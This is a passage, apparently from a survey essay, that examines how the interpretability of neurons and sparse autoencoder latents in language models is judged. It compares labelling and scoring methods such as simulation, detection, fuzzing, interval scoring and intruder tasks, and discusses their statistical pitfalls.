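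This view gives no reason to reject the either-or label, which takes the fewest bits of any in the table. "Korean text or HTTP requests" takes as many bits as "violin music or piano music", since the count doesn't depend on whether the two halves have anything in common. Someone who wants describability to imply coherence has to add a condition, as Elhage and colleagues did by asking for a single rule or category.

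Ayonrinde and colleagues also require what they call independent additivity. A person should be able to understand each latent separately, so that an explanation of several active latents is the sum of the individual explanations. They argue that this is necessary because there are far too many possible combinations of latents for people to cope with. An either-or latent arguably fails this condition, because someone who learns that it is active must look at other latents to find out whether the text is Korean or an HTTP request.

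A latent can also need a longer label because of what other latents cover, without being any less coherent. In an example from the same paper, an autoencoder has one latent for birds and another for all other animals. The second needs the label "animals other than birds" only because the first already covers birds.

### Several labels for one unit

A rater who has to give a polysemantic neuron one label must choose between the two in the table above. "Korean text" leaves out half of the neuron's behavior, and "text" covers far too much. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) avoid this choice in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* by giving every neuron or latent five labels.

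The PRISM method starts with 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations. A separate language model turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a standard algorithm uses these numbers to sort the texts into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model from Google, then reads 20 texts from each group and writes a label. The prompt forbids it to list the highlighted words, quote from the texts or write a whole sentence.

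The method then turns the five labels into lists of numbers too, and uses their average similarity as a score. The unit probably has one theme if the score is high, and is polysemantic if it is low. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single theme, got labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

This usefully separates describability from coherence, since each group can have a good label even when the groups have little in common. But there is little evidence that the score matches human judgment. One co-author labeled the groups for six units and rated how polysemantic each unit seemed, and Kopf and colleagues report a high correlation without giving a figure.

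Labels can also be similar to one another and still be wrong. Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write texts that fitted each label, and measured how often such a text activated the unit more than a random text did. Guessing would give 0.5. The latents of Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, had the most similar labels of all the units tested, but those labels scored only 0.43 on average. The score may be low partly because the test averages activations over a whole text, which puts latents that fire on only a few tokens at a disadvantage.

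For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the labels scored 0.65 on average, and the best of each neuron's five scored 0.85. Kopf and colleagues compare 0.85 with the 0.64 that Bills and colleagues' single labels scored on the same test. But picking the best of five raises the score of any set of labels. When Kopf and colleagues gave each neuron labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of the five still scored 0.65. It is fairer to compare the five labels' average of 0.65 with 0.64, which suggests that having five labels did not make the typical label any better.

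In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) let the number of labels per neuron vary. They argue that forcing a neuron into one description yields "vague generalizations". A language model first writes a broad description that keeps every plausible cue, a second step splits it into single conditions, and a third groups conditions with similar meanings. Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models. These counts probably depend on how many cues the language model lists in the first step, as well as on the neurons.

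Liu and colleagues then revise each label repeatedly to improve its predictions, but score it only on the examples in its own group. A neuron could have five labels that each score well on their own groups and still fire on many inputs that none of the labels covers.

### Finding words is easy

A language model asked for a label will usually write one, even if there is nothing to describe. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label all of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the labels captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%. GPT-4 may have missed clear themes in some of the other neurons, but the existence of a label was very weak evidence that a neuron had a clear theme.

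Kopf and colleagues showed this more directly with a control experiment. They gave Gemini groups of random sentences with the highlights shuffled, so there was no theme to find, but Gemini still wrote labels. These labels scored 0.54 on average, close to chance, but the best label in each set of five reached 0.68.

A label can fit the data well without explaining the neuron. Mu and Andreas also studied a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. The best label for one of its neurons had an overlap of 0.586, far higher than for a typical image neuron. The label amounts to "the first sentence contains a noun, and the second does not contain 'sleeping', 'alone' or 'nobody'". That description fits a large share of ordinary sentence pairs, and Mu and Andreas classified the neuron's meaning as unclear.

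Human raters can at least decline to give a label, as they often did in the studies by Elhage and colleagues and by Kissane and colleagues. But people are good at seeing patterns that aren't there. Elhage and colleagues warn that some of the rules their raters found could easily have been wrong, particularly because the raters saw few cases where a neuron did not activate on text that fitted the rule.

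Defenders of describability can reply that a label should be specific, and that raters can judge this too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) treats a label as a claim that a neuron fires on "all and only" the inputs that refer to a concept. The vague label "text" meets the "only" condition for every latent in a language model, but it fails the "all" condition unless the latent fires everywhere. A rater who wants to reward specific labels can therefore ask whether a narrower label would fit the examples equally well.

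Kissane and colleagues similarly tested two broader labels for the "board" latent and found that both parts of the original label were necessary. If the latent responded to induction in general, it would fire on any repeated token. They gave the model the same random sequence of tokens twice in a row, and the latent fired only where "board" had come next the first time. If it fired whenever the model expected "board", it would fire on a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a "chalk-", which the model confidently completes with "board". The latent did not fire on that sentence until they added a mention of a chalkboard earlier in the text.

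## The view that interpretable means the label predicts when the latent fires

Writing a label does not show that the label is right. Neuronpedia labels one latent in Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, as responding to English negative contractions that use "n't". The label is short and clear, and a rater who saw only the examples would probably accept it. *SAGE* (2025) describes a system in which a language model tests labels like this one on new sentences. In these tests, the latent did not fire on "won't" or "don't", but only on the ending of "can't".

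People who equate interpretability with predictability want every label tested on how well it predicts when the latent fires. If two raters disagree about whether a latent is describable, it is hard to say who is right, because each is reporting an impression. A wrong prediction is much harder to dispute. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL, and even those with the highest confidence had high error rates.

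### Predicting the activation at each token

Bills and colleagues used simulation scoring on GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 first reads texts with a neuron's activations marked and writes a label. It then gets the label and some text without the activations, and estimates the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the true activations. Scale doesn't affect the correlation, so estimates that are all half the true value still score 1.

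A little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8, and Bills and colleagues found most of those neurons "not very interesting".

The result depends heavily on which text is used for the test. Bills and colleagues used a mixture of the neuron's strongest examples and random text. Bricken and colleagues point out that for a latent that rarely fires, this mixture mostly tests whether the predictor can tell strong activations from zero.

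Such a test is also lenient toward broad labels. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has high recall because it covers most of the text that activates the latent, but low precision because much of the text it covers doesn't activate the latent.

Suppose, for example, that activations are either on or off and that the test text has 1,000 tokens. The latent fires on 20 occurrences of "stop" and not on five others, so predictions from the broad label have a correlation of 0.89 with the actual activations. In ordinary text, perhaps only one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "won't". For a rare latent, the correlation is roughly the square root of precision times recall, so the same label and latent would score √(0.1 × 1), or about 0.32.

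Bricken and colleagues used a different mixture of examples. Claude wrote a label after reading 49 examples. In a new conversation, it used the label to predict each token's activation, from 0 to 9, in 60 other nine-token examples, making 540 predictions per latent. Half of the 60 examples came from across the activation range, ten were random, and the other 20 showed the latent's top tokens in contexts where they don't normally activate it. For a latent that fires on "the" in texts about machine learning, these 20 would contain "the" in other kinds of text, and the label "the" would lead to many wrong predictions.

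They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. If the true activations are 0, 0, 2 and 8, predictions of 0, 0, 1 and 2 get a perfect score. When Claude predicted the same value for every token, usually zero, the correlation was undefined and they gave the latent a score of zero. Claude's predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons, which agrees with the human ratings.

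Because of a formatting mistake, the predictor received Claude's full reasoning rather than just a short label in 13% of cases for latents and 19% for neurons. That reasoning could mention specific words that activate the unit, but Bricken and colleagues found that the mistake made no significant difference to the scores.

### Yes-or-no predictions

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argue that a label should work as a yes-or-no classifier of whether the latent fires. A latent's activation is zero on nearly all text, so most of the variation is between zero and not zero. Someone who knows when the latent fires can capture most of that variation by guessing its average strength each time.

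Yes-or-no tests are also much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that using them to score 100,000 latents, with Llama 3.1 70B as the predictor and 100 examples per latent, would cost about $600 to $700. Simulation would cost $3,600 to $18,700, depending on the method.

Their two main tests are detection, which uses whole passages, and fuzzing, which uses highlighted tokens. In both, the predictor gets the label and judges five passages at a time. In one worked example from the fuzzing prompt, the label is about positions in American football. Highlighting "tight end" counts as correct, but highlighting "about" and "men" in a sentence about line coaches counts as incorrect, even though that sentence is also about football.

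| Test | What the predictor decides | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly the latent fires at each token | The absolute scale of the activations |
| Detection | Whether any token in the passage activates the latent | Position and strength |
| Fuzzing | Whether the highlighted tokens activate the latent | Strength, and finding the position unaided |

Detection ignores how strongly a latent fires, which matters for latents like the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. The label "bridges and tourist attractions" might do well on detection, even though it doesn't show that the strongest activations are nearly all about one bridge.

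A latent can do well on one test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent labeled "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters". It scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the predictor only had to recognize that the highlighted text was part of a link, but 0.19 on simulation, where the predictor had to work out which parts of the link activate the latent.

Another latent, whose label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It fires on phrases such as "is needed". The predictor accepted such phrases when they were highlighted, but without highlights it could not predict which passages would contain an activation, since nearly every passage has a verb that roughly fits. The label describes the right tokens but is too vague about their context.

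Across 800 labels, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection, but detection and simulation correlated at only 0.44. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 labels described particular activating texts. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Because the raters could see the activations, their ratings don't show how well people would predict unseen activations.

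### Easy and hard passages

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, includes a version of detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the details. GPT-4o-mini writes a label from 15 windows of text, each 21 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked. It then gets the label and 14 new windows without marks, and lists the ones in which it expects the latent to fire. Two of the 14 contain very strong activations, two come from the rest of the activation range, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen, and ten are random. The score is the share of the 14 that GPT-4o-mini classifies correctly.

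If the latent rarely fires, ten of the windows will almost always be silent, so a predictor that always answers "none" scores 10/14, or 71%. A label that fits only the two strongest windows, and produces no false positives, scores 12/14, or 86%. A label can therefore score well even if it is wrong about every activation outside the very top.

Random windows are also easy to reject. Paulo and colleagues note that most latents fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random passage is unlikely to contain even the token that the latent responds to. If a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", ten random windows will probably contain no "stop", so the broad label "stop" will score as well as the exact one.

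This may explain why many automatic labels are too broad. In an informal check, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used language models to turn labels into text-search patterns and compared the matches with the latents' activations. About half the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

Harder passages would expose such labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 passages in which the latent does not fire but another latent with a similar pattern does. Bricken and colleagues' 20 out-of-context examples serve the same purpose. A label that distinguishes a latent from its closest neighbors is more impressive than one that only distinguishes it from random text, even if it scores lower.

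### When people make the predictions

Language models make most of these predictions, but in *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also had people make them. They trained autoencoders with a new method and used GPT-5-mini to predict activations. To check its predictions, they recruited three annotators from a university and gave them 30 latents. For each latent, an annotator read the activating examples, wrote a label of at most 30 words, and picked out which of 15 new texts would activate the latent. Each annotator made 450 predictions in total.

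Jin and colleagues report a 97.3% match and a correlation of 0.74. The match is the share of predictions on which an annotator and GPT-5-mini gave the same answer. It does not measure the annotators' accuracy, because a mistake they shared with the model also counted as a match. The three annotators made 450 predictions each and differed from the model on 10, 15 and 11 of them.

The annotators' accuracy can still be estimated from that of GPT-5-mini, which was right about 92% of the time on the two types of autoencoder that the 30 latents came from. An annotator who differs from the model on 2.7% of the texts can be at most 2.7 percentage points more or less accurate. If these latents were typical, the annotators were right on roughly 89% to 95% of the texts.

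Each latent has two scores, one from the annotator's predictions and one from the model's, and the correlation of 0.74 measures whether the same latents score high on both. The correlations for the three annotators were 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86. A correlation can be much lower than the match rate when most scores are close to the maximum, because one different answer out of 15 moves a latent's score by almost seven points.

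These results suggest that GPT-5-mini is a reasonable substitute for a person in this task. They are weaker evidence about labels, because the annotators had already studied the activating examples when they made their predictions. An annotator who wrote a poor label could still have predicted well from memory. To test the label alone, one person would have to write it and another, who had never seen the examples, make the predictions. Bricken and colleagues separated the two steps for Claude by starting a new conversation between them.

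### What 92.5% accuracy means in ordinary text

Even with a good predictor, accuracy on a test can be a poor guide to how well a label works in ordinary text. Suppose a latent fires on one passage in 1,000, and someone using its label predicts correctly on 90% of the passages where the latent fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. If half the test passages are of each kind, as in Paulo and colleagues' tests, the reader's accuracy is 92.5%.

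The same reader then goes through 100,000 ordinary passages:

| | Reader flags it | Reader doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fires (100 passages) | 90 | 10 |
| Latent is silent (99,900 passages) | 4,995 | 94,905 |

The latent fires on only 90 of the 5,085 passages the reader flags, or 1.8%. Anyone who used the label to find text that activates the latent would be wrong more than 98% of the time. If most of the flagged passages actually fit the label, the latent also has low sensitivity.

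Measuring accuracy on ordinary text instead would not help, because the reader would score 95.0% and someone who never flagged anything would score 99.9%. For a rare latent, the error rate on passages where it does not fire matters most. For half of the reader's flags to be correct, the reader could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of these passages.

Current tests are far too small to measure such a low rate. Paulo and colleagues used 100 silent passages per latent, more than most tests use. But a reader who makes no mistakes on 100 silent passages could still have a true error rate of almost 3%. In that case, only about 3% of the flagged passages in the example would activate the latent.

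Researchers have good reason not to test on ordinary text, since they would need 100,000 passages to find 100 that activate this latent. Bricken and colleagues tried to get around this by weighting each test example according to how common its type is in real data. Nearly all the weight then went to the random examples, and many latents' scores fell close to zero. They also noted that this weighting favors labels that are too narrow, because someone who almost always predicts zero can score well, and even a small rate of false predictions lowers the score a lot.

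Neither mixture is right for every purpose. A balanced test is an efficient way to compare two labels for the same latent, but it can't show how often a label will be right in practice. It would be more useful to report the two error rates separately, along with how often the latent fires. Readers could then work out the result for any mixture:

share of flagged passages that activate the latent = r·p / (r·p + e·(1 − p))

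Here p is the share of passages on which the latent fires, r is the share of those passages that the reader flags, and e is the share of the other passages that the reader flags by mistake.

### What can cause a low score

The most common objection to these tests, which Paulo and Belrose also make, is that a low score doesn't show what went wrong. The latent may have no clear pattern, the label may describe the pattern badly, or the predictor may misapply a good label.

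Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that would seem meaningless if judged only by the score of a bad label. That label, written from examples across the whole activation range, was a rambling description of words near prepositions and articles. It scored 0.54 on detection, hardly better than guessing. A second label, written only from the latent's top examples, described food and leftovers and scored 0.89.

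The top examples don't always produce the better label. For another latent, they led to a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, which missed part of what the latent responds to and scored 0.74. Examples from the whole range produced a label that also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy" and scored 0.93.

In other cases, the label writer invents a pattern. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a latent whose existing label was about third-person singular verbs. New sentences written to fit that label did not activate the latent, which responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

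Scores also depend on the predictor, especially in simulation. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got higher simulation scores than Llama 3.1 70B, while the two models' detection and fuzzing scores were similar. Estimating a number for every token is harder than answering yes or no, so a weak predictor probably lowers scores more in simulation.

There is also the luck of the draw. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 latents from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They measured how well the scores held up with a statistic called the intraclass correlation:

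ICC = (variation between latents) / (variation between latents + variation within each latent)

A value near 1 means that each latent's score stays about the same when the procedure changes, while a value near 0 means that its score in one run barely predicts its score in the next. Each cell below gives the figure for Pythia first, then the figure for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
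|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a label made little difference to simulation and detection scores, which counts in favor of these tests. But the scores changed greatly with a new random draw of examples from the same text. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as expected by chance, or less. Changing the source of the text is a less fair test, since a latent may behave differently on code and on encyclopedia articles.

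Averages over many latents were steadier. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 for all four text sources. However, the differences between types of autoencoder were also mostly small, and no type scored consistently higher. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. A small gap in scores between autoencoders from different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one has more predictable latents.

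### What defenders can reply

Defenders of predictability can accept all of this and argue that high scores are still informative. If the test includes enough difficult text, a high score requires a latent with a pattern, a label that captures the pattern and a predictor that can apply the label. A low score shows only that one label failed with one predictor. On this view, a score is a lower bound on how predictable the latent is.

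Better labels can raise that bound. Scores rose when Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples to its labels and revise the labels after seeing how the neuron responded. More capable label writers also got higher scores, and people still wrote better labels than GPT-4, so some of the poor results from 2023 were due to the labels.

The more labels researchers try for a latent, the more likely it is that one scores well by chance. Researchers who keep revising a label therefore need to score the final version on text that they did not use to choose it.

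Using more than one test can help identify what is wrong with a label. The latent for linking verbs scored high on fuzzing and low on detection, which suggested that its label included too little about context. Paulo and colleagues recommend combining tests for this reason.

Defenders can also compare two groups of units using the same label writer, predictor and procedure. Bricken and colleagues compared latents with neurons this way, and a weak predictor would have lowered both groups' scores. The method works less well when one group is harder to put into words. *Beyond a Bag of Features* looked at latents that fire on a noun but not when an adjective precedes it. These latents scored slightly lower than latents that kept firing. The paper suggests that current automatic labels may capture them less well, but the scores would also fit if the latents were less coherent.

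Defenders of predictability would call a latent uninterpretable if it still scores badly after several good attempts at a label, with a capable predictor and plenty of test text. Bills and colleagues mention two different reasons a neuron might keep scoring badly. It may respond to many unrelated things, or to a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for.

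## The view that the meaning must hold from weak to strong activations

A label can predict a latent's strongest activations but be wrong about most of the others. Some researchers would not call such a latent interpretable, because they want one theme to fit its activations at every strength.

Bricken and colleagues adopted this standard because they saw a weakness in their earlier work, which had judged units mainly by their top examples. Polysemantic neurons can easily pass that test. For example, a neuron might fire equally often on Korean text and on HTTP requests, with activations that average 6 on Korean and 5 on HTTP requests, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. HTTP requests would then make up half of all the activating examples but less than 3% of the strongest 0.1%. A rater who reads 20 examples from that strongest 0.1% will usually see at most one HTTP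 request, which is enough for the neuron to score a 4 or 5 on the five-point scale in *Llama Scope*.

### Top examples depend on the dataset

Top examples can also mislead because they depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) recorded one activation per sentence for neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 ask about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they begin with a date and describe an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In online novels, they describe someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A rater who saw only one of these datasets could have given the neuron a confident label, but the label would have depended on which dataset they saw.

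Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 4 of the 29 random sets. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then repeated the exercise with random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of neurons. There is no particular reason for a model to learn a concept that matches an arbitrary sum, yet both annotators found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets. This is probably because BERT turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, which works like a position in space, and similar sentences end up close together. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore often neighbors with something in common, even if the direction itself means nothing.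 Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences at the edge differ between datasets. The annotators may have imagined some of the patterns, since the one who found the most per set found almost three times as many as the one who found the fewest.

A neuron can seem to have different meanings in different datasets partly because some datasets activate it more weakly than others. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron less than every top sentence from the other. Pooling the two datasets would place the weaker set further down the activation range, with a different theme.

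Checking weak to strong activations in a single dataset is not enough, however, because a rater could find a consistent pattern in Quora questions that does not exist in novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each of four datasets into fifths by activation and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from the weakest fifth to the strongest. In any one dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% did so in all four.

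One remedy is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets, and argues that a consistent pattern means more when the examples come from several of them. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text. Bricken and colleagues also used the Pile, so their results are less vulnerable to this problem than results from Quora questions would be.

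### Fourteen points for each interval

In Bricken and colleagues' study, the rater first forms one interpretation of a latent or neuron from the output tokens it promotes and the examples in all 11 intervals of its activation range. The rater then scores an interval on five items.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 |
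| How well the promoted output tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether output tokens that don't fit differ clearly in effect size from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The points add up to 15, but the maximum is 14. The single point for a clear separation is available only if some output tokens don't fit, and in that case the item above it can't get the full 3. An interval can therefore reach 14 if all the promoted tokens fit, or if most of them do and the rest form a distinct group.

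The points for specificity discourage the rater from choosing a theme so broad that it fits everything. For the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, "landmarks and tourist attractions" would fit more of the weak examples than "the Golden Gate Bridge", but it would earn fewer points for specificity. The rater has to weigh how well a theme fits the weak examples against how specific it is.

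Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote the paper, did the rating blind, scoring 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median interval from a latent scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which means that he could not form a hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues regard anything above 8 as quite interpretable, though they call this threshold very subjective.

The gap between latents and neurons is so large that a different rater would probably find it too. There is much less evidence about individual latents. Jermyn scored 412 intervals across 162 units, an average of about 2.5 of the 11 intervals per unit, so the results can't show that a typical latent keeps its theme down to its weakest activations. Stronger intervals also fitted the interpretations better than weaker ones, and the total scores may understate this difference because most of the rubric's items concern the latent as a whole.

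Bricken and colleagues suggest that the weaker intervals may fit less well because a latent's pattern is at a slight angle to the one they would have liked to find. Suppose the ideal pattern responds only to a theme, the learned pattern is at an angle θ to it, and the error is in the direction of something unrelated. Then, roughly:

activation = cos θ · (strength of the theme) + sin θ · (strength of the unrelated thing)

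If the angle is 20°, a text that contains only the theme, at a strength of 10, produces an activation of 9.4, and a text that contains only the unrelated thing, at the same strength, produces 3.4. If neither strength exceeds 10, any activation above 3.4 requires some of the theme, while a weaker one can come from either. A small error in the pattern therefore affects the meaning of weak activations most.

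Researchers can check the whole range by counting, but only for the few latents that respond to a small, well-defined set of tokens. Bricken and colleagues did this for a latent that fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, but the share is 98% for activations above 5 and only 25% where the latent is barely active. These figures are probably a little low because the count treats punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts as not Arabic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a similar count for a latent that fires mostly on apostrophes. That latent is also more consistent at high activations.

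It isn't obvious whether the Arabic latent passes. Three quarters of its weakest activations are on something other than Arabic, but Arabic is about 190 times as common among the weakest activations as in the training text, so they are far from random. People who want the theme to hold at every activation strength need to decide how much worse the fit can get before the latent fails.

### Rating one activation at a time

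References to neuroscience can't be counted the way Arabic letters can, so Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus read examples and rate what they call specificity, which is how well a feature's label fits each example.

| Score | How the label relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text near it |
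| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or related to a part of the text away from the highlight |
| 0 | It is irrelevant to the whole text |

Claude rated about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, which were labelled as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Templeton and colleagues chose these latents because they were easy to label, and checked some of the ratings by hand. Strong activations fitted all four labels very well, and the scores fell as the activations weakened.

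Some of that decline is expected whenever a label comes from the top examples, since it describes those examples best. This can't explain all of it, because Jermyn based his interpretations on the whole range of activations and still found a decline.

Text can also get a low score despite a real connection to the label. The transit latent activates weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. A rater given the label "transit infrastructure" could easily score this text 0. Templeton and colleagues see the activation as a sign that weak activations keep some of the theme, perhaps because a hole in a metal plate and a tunnel under a river are both ways through something.

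They give several possible reasons for the decline, with different consequences for whether a latent is interpretable. The model may use activation strength to represent how confident it is that a concept is present. Weak activations would then mean the same thing as strong ones but be wrong more often. Or the latent may respond strongly to central examples of a concept and weakly to related ones, as when the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The label would then describe only the center of a broader theme. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at low activations, in which case a better label would solve the problem.

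The other explanations cast more doubt on whether the latent is interpretable. The autoencoder may have failed to separate two things that the model keeps apart, or the model's own patterns may overlap, so that one concept partly triggers the pattern for another. In either case, no single theme would fit the weak activations, however carefully it was worded. Scores would fall as activations weaken under all of these explanations, so the scores don't help much in choosing between them.

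### Intruders from other strengths

Paulo and Belrose also used their intruder task to compare activation strengths. In the published version of their study, they extended their own ratings to 105 latents and found the intruder 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. Accuracy in the weakest decile was up to 20 points lower than in the strongest.

If human accuracy fell by the full 20 points, from 78% to 58%, then after correcting for lucky guesses, raters would have recognized the intruder in about 73% of trials with the strongest examples and 48% with the weakest. That is a considerable drop, but weak examples still have much more in common than texts chosen at random. The most coherent latents, those with average scores above 80%, stayed above 75% even in the low deciles, while less coherent latents dropped more sharply.

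Paulo and Belrose then changed the task so that all five texts activate the latent. Four come from one decile and the intruder from another. If a latent is a simple on-off signal for one theme, texts from different deciles should look alike, and the rater should find the intruder only 20% of the time. If a latent instead tracks something that comes in degrees, such as how angry a text is, neighboring deciles should be hard to tell apart and distant ones easier, and it should make no difference which of the two deciles the intruder comes from.

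Llama 3.1 70B did this task for 3,700 latents. Its accuracy was highest, at 51%, when four texts came from the strongest activation decile and the intruder came from the weakest. When the four texts came from a low decile, its accuracy was essentially never better than chance, and it fell to about 13% when the intruder came from a high decile.

Paulo and Belrose say they can rule out that most latents are both on-off signals and monosemantic. Llama's average accuracy of 51% doesn't quite establish this. The average would also be 51% if 61% of the latents were perfect on-off signals and Llama always found the intruder for the other 39%. But Llama is very unlikely to have been that good. Even people found only 78% of intruders in the highest deciles when the intruder did not activate the latent. If Llama matched that on every latent that is not an on-off signal, such latents would have to make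 up 53% of the total, or more if Llama did worse. The conclusion is therefore probably right, though by a smaller margin than "rule out" suggests. It would be safer if every decile had a similar number of highlighted tokens, because otherwise Llama could have found some intruders by counting highlights.

The idea that the latent tracks degrees doesn't fit the results very well either, because they depend so heavily on which decile the intruder comes from. The 13% is especially odd because random guessing would give 20%, so Llama must sometimes have had a reason to reject the right answer. If it wrongly ruled out the strong text in a share s of the trials and guessed among all five texts in the rest, then (1 − s) · 20% = 13%, and s is 35%.

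The likely reason is that the strong text is the clearest example of the theme. A text about the Golden Gate Bridge fits in among four about assorted landmarks, although a text about a museum would stand out among four about the bridge. Llama would also pick one of the weak texts if only some of them fitted the strong theme, because the strong text would resemble one or two of the others and the unrelated texts would stand out more.

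A latent that fires strongly on Korean and weakly on HTTP requests would give a different result, because one example of either kind would stand out among four of the other. On average, weak examples therefore seem to have a looser or patchier version of the strong theme rather than a separate theme. Many of the 3,700 latents could still be exceptions.

In the preprint of the same study, Paulo and Belrose also tried to tell the deciles apart with a small language model that compares whole passages. The model did little better than chance, except with the top decile. They suspect that the tokens a latent fires on change with activation strength, while the surrounding text stays much the same. A rater who judges weak examples mainly by their topic might therefore miss a difference.

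### Two ways for weak examples to agree

Weak examples can share a theme with each other without sharing the theme of the strong ones. The ordinary intruder task takes its four activating texts from one decile, so it tests only whether those texts share a theme. Interval scoring compares the weak examples with an interpretation of the whole latent, so it tests whether they share the strong examples' theme. The table shows the results to expect from a capable rater when the strong examples have one clear theme.

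| What the weak examples share | Ordinary intruder task, weak decile | Interval score, weak interval | Weak intruder among strong texts | Strong intruder among weak texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong theme | High | High | Chance | Chance |
| A looser version of it | Fairly high | Middling | Above chance | Chance or lower |
| A different theme | High | Low | High | High |
| Nothing | Chance | Low | High | Chance |

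Interval scoring can't distinguish a latent whose theme changes between strong and weak activations from one whose weak activations are random. The difference matters because a latent with two themes might need two labels, one for each part of its activation range, while no label would help with random firing.

Whether a latent that changes its theme gets a low interval score also depends on the rater. A rater who has read the whole range could describe the latent as "Korean text or HTTP requests" and find that every interval fits. The confidence and specificity items would have to compensate for this, and the rubric does not explicitly require a single theme.

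Bricken and colleagues scored intervals for a one-layer model, while Paulo and Belrose ran their intruder tasks on a different model with a different type of autoencoder. To find out how many latents belong in each row of the table, someone would have to use both methods on the same latents.

### Do weak activations matter?

Templeton and colleagues are not very concerned about low scores for the weakest activations. They expect these activations to mean little, and they observed that rounding them to zero can improve specificity without adding much to the reconstruction error. They also note that the strongest activations affect the model's behavior most. Bricken and colleagues explain that in a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation, so an activation of 10 has about ten times the effect of an activation of 1. They think the same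 is broadly true of larger models but acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument for this.

Critics reply that weak activations are far more common than strong ones. The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes this point about the Golden Gate Bridge latent. By Claude's ratings, the latent's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. The post estimates by eye from the published graph that the latent is active enough to deserve its name in less than 10% of cases. It compares naming the latent after the bridge to calling water "the drowning liquid".

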